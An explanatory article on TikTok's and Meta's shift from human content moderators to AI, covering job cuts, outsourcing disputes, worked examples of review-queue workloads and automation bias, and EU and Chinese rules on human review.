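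TikTok told a committee of MPs that the changes would make moderation faster and more effective "through the use of AI, third parties and specialist teams". The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, complained that the company had shared no credible data to support this. TikTok replied that her account didn't reflect the facts and pointed to the statistics it publishes every quarter.

TikTok's letter mentions "third parties", and Radio Royal reported that Sky News understood agency workers in other countries would replace some of the London moderators. This could save TikTok a lot of money even without AI. Some moderators in Colombia who worked for the outsourcing firm Teleperformance earned as little as £235 a month in 2022, compared with about £2,000 in Britain, according to TBIJ's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024).

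Unions suspected that the motive was union-busting. In an open letter, *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok*, the British union federation TUC objected that TikTok had announced the cuts eight days before a vote on union recognition. TikTok denied the accusation. According to DIGIT, it also said that roughly a third of the affected London jobs were in a team that did work such as data labelling, so moving from moderation to annotation wouldn't have protected those workers.

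The cuts continued in July 2026, when TikTok announced plans to remove 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its staff there. Israel reports that the jobs were mainly in the trust and safety department, which also serves the Middle East and Latin America. The workers' union said the staff at risk included people who write the rules, people who know local languages, and specialists in child abuse and self-harm. By mid-August the company was planning 320 new posts, which would reduce the net loss to about 300, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026).

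TikTok also cut trust and safety jobs in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, The Straits Times reported in *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). In August it announced 250 job cuts in the United States and the closure of its Nashville office, citing efficiency, according to Begeek's *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis* (2026).

#### What 97% automation leaves

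TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). The 97% figure covers only removals, so it doesn't measure how much of the work people do. It leaves out the videos that a person watched and decided to keep, as well as rejected complaints. It also doesn't show how much harmful content stayed up.

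Three per cent of 188 million is 5.6 million videos in the quarter, or about 62,000 a day. Judging those alone, at 45 seconds each, would take around 180 employees, using the earlier staffing calculation. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that people protect the public from what the software misses. She said moderators see material including terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape and self-harm.

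### Meta's outside reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside firms to enforce its rules. These firms include Accenture, a consultancy, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said AI would take on repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing their methods. People would still make the riskiest decisions, including those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

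By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review. Meta planned for language models to handle over 90% of review requests for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, overstates this plan. A company that automates 90% of some requests may still need far more than 10% of its reviewers, especially if the remaining cases take longer.

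The Decoder, summarising a *Financial Times* report, says that Meta expected the change to save billions of dollars a year and that contractors were already losing their jobs because of it. Meta disputed that cost was the reason for the change and said the models were better.

The largest cut at a Meta contractor came before the March announcement. In 2025, the Canadian firm Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona after Meta ended a contract that dated from 2018. Most of the unions agreed to the terms, but a smaller one, FIST, sued both companies. In court in September 2026, it argued that the layoffs were retaliation, because more than half of the workers had begun legal action over pay that varied with the language they worked in. Some had also complained of psychological harm. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that the companies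 gave economic reasons for the layoffs, and that Meta called its relationship with Telus "purely commercial". The court had not yet ruled.

Neither side's account shows that AI replaced the Barcelona team. FIST argued that Telus still offered services elsewhere in Europe, so the work may have moved there.

Meta employees critical of the change told *The Guardian* in November 2026 that "skeleton teams" were now doing the moderation, with some teams cut by half or two thirds (Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). They also said that the AI struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

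Meta has already retreated from a plan to replace staff with AI, though the plan wasn't specifically about moderators. It considered cutting some teams across the company by up to 60%, then cancelled a second round of layoffs because its AI agents performed worse than it expected, according to Stan (2026) in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*.

### The work that has grown

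Some annotators have lost their jobs while their employers were hiring others. In September 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI laid off about 500 annotators, roughly a third of its annotation team. It said it would need fewer general "tutors" and ten times as many specialists, in fields including medicine, finance and safety. The company may not have met that target, and few of the 500 could have retrained as doctors to qualify for the medical roles.

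GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that supplies people to rate Google's AI answers, laid off more than 200 raters in August 2025. Some of them linked the layoffs to complaints about pay and conditions, and feared that their ratings were training an automated system to replace them. Google said that GlobalLogic, as the employer, was responsible for their working conditions.

Generative AI has also created new jobs, such as testing models for harmful answers, comparing AI-made pictures and reading samples of users' conversations. Meta says experts will also "design, train, oversee, and evaluate" its moderation systems. Some of this work may go to existing employees. Meta assigned some of its engineers to label data before a round of layoffs in 2026, according to *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026).

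Spending figures can exaggerate the number of new jobs. The consultancy estimate that AFP reported is for the data labelling market to grow about 4.5-fold in five years. If companies replaced labellers at OpenAI's old rate of $12.50 an hour with specialists at $56, they could spend all the extra money without paying for any more hours of work.

### How a smaller share becomes a longer queue

TikTok's system shows how automation can create work for reviewers as well as remove it. TikTok told MPs in *Follow-ups from 25 February oral evidence session* (2025) that AI checks everything users upload and passes possible problems to human reviewers. The length of their queue therefore depends on both the number of uploads and the share the AI passes on.

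If a chatbot company improves its filter to halve the share of answers sent to reviewers, but the number of answers triples, reviewers will receive 50% more answers than before.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a day | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Share sent to reviewers | 1% | 0.5% |
| Items in the queue | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Hours of review at 45 seconds each | 125 | 187.5 |
| Reviewers employed | 29 | 44 |

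If the volume of material triples and the flagged share halves, the review queue grows by half, from 10,000 items to 15,000. To keep it at 10,000, the company would have to cut the flagged share to a third of what it was.

This assumes that every item takes the same time, but automation usually removes the easy ones. According to TechRound, Meta's language models take posts out of the review queue when they are highly confident that the posts break no rules. Suppose 8,000 of the original 10,000 items are easy and take 30 seconds each, while the other 2,000 are hard and take 105 seconds each, so the average is still 45 seconds. A model then clears 90% of the easy items.

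| | No model | With the model | With the model and triple the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 8,000 | 800 | 2,400 |
| Hard items | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Total queue | 10,000 | 2,800 | 8,400 |
| Average time per item | 45 seconds | 84 seconds | 84 seconds |
| Hours of review | 125 | 65 | 195 |

The model removes 72% of the items from the review queue but only 48% of the work. When traffic triples, the queue is still shorter than it was before the model was used, but reviewing it takes 56% more hours. A company that reported only the number of items would seem to need fewer reviewers when it needed more.

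These results depend on the invented growth in traffic. If traffic stayed the same, the company in the second example could employ about half as many reviewers. The cuts at TikTok and Meta may mean that their models improved faster than their traffic grew, or that the companies accepted less human checking.

Demand for reviewers can also rise suddenly, which averages don't show. After the Southport stabbings in July 2024 led to riots in Britain, TikTok set up a command centre with over 100 people from ten teams, although its AI was already checking every upload. A company that employs only enough reviewers for a quiet week will have too few during a riot.

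#### More disturbing hours

A more precise filter can also make each reviewer's day worse, because more of the answers they judge are harmful. In the earlier staffing example, someone judging 80 answers an hour for six hours would see about 36 harmful ones with the less precise filter and about 214 with the more precise one.

That is six times as many disturbing items per person, although fewer people see them. The health survey of moderators linked daily exposure to greater distress, so a company that saves money by removing harmless items has good reason to shorten its reviewers' shifts.

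Meta's plan could instead protect reviewers if AI decides the obviously graphic cases without showing them to anyone. Reviewers would then get more appeals and ambiguous posts, which may be tiring but are less likely to involve a video of a murder.

### Are the models better?

Meta says that in its latest tests, AI systems enforcing its rules "on average" made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations, according to Harrison Dupré.

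These percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying error rates. For example, if reviewers wrongly removed 100 posts in a test, the models would have wrongly removed 87. If reviewers found 800 of 1,000 violations, the models would have found 880 and missed 120. Those would be useful improvements, but some people would still lose posts that broke no rules.

The average also covers very different kinds of content. In March, Meta reported that in early tests its models had found twice as many cases of adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If the models did so much better than average in that category, they presumably did worse than average in others, and in some they may have been less accurate than people. In 2025, Meta claimed better-than-human performance only for "select policy areas", as quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans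 with AI*.

Meta's numbers and its employees' complaints can therefore both be right. The average would still improve if a model beat reviewers on English-language spam, which is common, but did badly on satire in a less widely spoken language. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from around 80 languages, but they may not work equally well in all of them.

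Averages are especially unhelpful for assessing children's safety because the worst mistakes are rare. In *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe*, Burne (2026) reports a former Meta trainer's argument that human reviewers remain essential in this area.

The comparison with people is also partly circular. Meta trained its models on reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. The models may have learned the reviewers' mistakes along with their good judgement. If Meta keeps too few reviewers, it will also have fewer new decisions to train the models on new slang or a changed rule.

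The case for automation is much clearer on cost. At the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama, a person judging 80 items an hour costs about $156 per 1,000 items. Even the most expensive language model in the earlier comparison cost $4.45 per 1,000 short messages, about a thirty-fifth as much. On videos, *AI vs. Human Moderators* found that people were more accurate than the models but cost many times more.

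This difference also makes it affordable to combine models and people. A company could have the most expensive of those models check 1,000 messages and a person check 20 of them for $7.58, about a twentieth of the cost of having people read all 1,000. But the person would have to disagree with the model when it was wrong.

### Accepting the machine's answer

People who work with automated systems often trust them too much, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. Researchers have studied it for decades in pilots and doctors. A reviewer who sees a model's label before judging a post is also tempted to trust it too much, particularly when accepting the label takes one click and rejecting it requires an explanation.

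Suppose a model labels 1,000 items and gets 50 wrong. Anna corrects 40 of the mistakes, while Ben corrects five. Neither changes a correct label.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Mistakes left | 10 | 45 |
| Agreement with the model | 96% | 99.5% |

A manager who measured quality by agreement with the model would reward Ben, and one under pressure to automate might cite his 99.5% agreement as evidence that the model no longer needed a reviewer.

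Better models could make this worse. If a model gets only five items in 1,000 wrong, a reviewer checking 80 an hour will come across a mistake about every two and a half hours. It is difficult to stay alert for that long when clicking "accept" is usually right.

Explanations don't necessarily help reviewers. Liartis and colleagues found irrelevant details in a model's explanations of its wrong flags, and these details could make a bad label more convincing.

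A company can measure how often reviewers defer to a model's labels by giving them some wrong labels and counting how many they correct. It could also hide the model's label on a random tenth of items and compare the reviewers' decisions with those on the rest. If reviewers called 8% of posts harmful when they saw no label, but agreed with the model that 12% were harmful when they did, the labels would be changing their judgement. Hiding every label until the reviewer has decided would avoid the problem but lose any time the labels save.

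### Where the rules still require people

China's rules for AI services guarantee only a small amount of human work. The Standardization Administration of China recommends that a text service manually check at least 5,600 items in total across its training data, answers and refusals. At 45 seconds each, the checks would take 70 hours, or about six days for two people. The minimum is the same whether a service has ten thousand users or a hundred million.

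Under the rule, a live service must have enough monitoring staff for its scale, which could mean many more people as the service grows. But the rule sets no fixed ratio, so a provider could argue that better software has reduced the number it needs.

Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users challenge decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and platforms can't rely on automated means alone. Small companies are generally exempt.

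How many jobs this protects depends on what counts as supervision. One reviewer could read every complaint in full, or approve hundreds of a model's proposed decisions in an hour. The second arrangement would save a lot of money, but if the reviewer behaved like Ben, users would in practice be appealing one model's decision to another model.

The Act does make cuts easier to see. The largest platforms must report how many people moderate content in each official EU language, and platforms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. British MPs, who had to ask TikTok for its evidence, can't rely on those rules because Britain has left the EU.

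Article 20 covers services that spread users' content to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot probably falls outside it, so someone whose harmless question about a bleeding cut was blocked may have no right under that article to have a person review the block.
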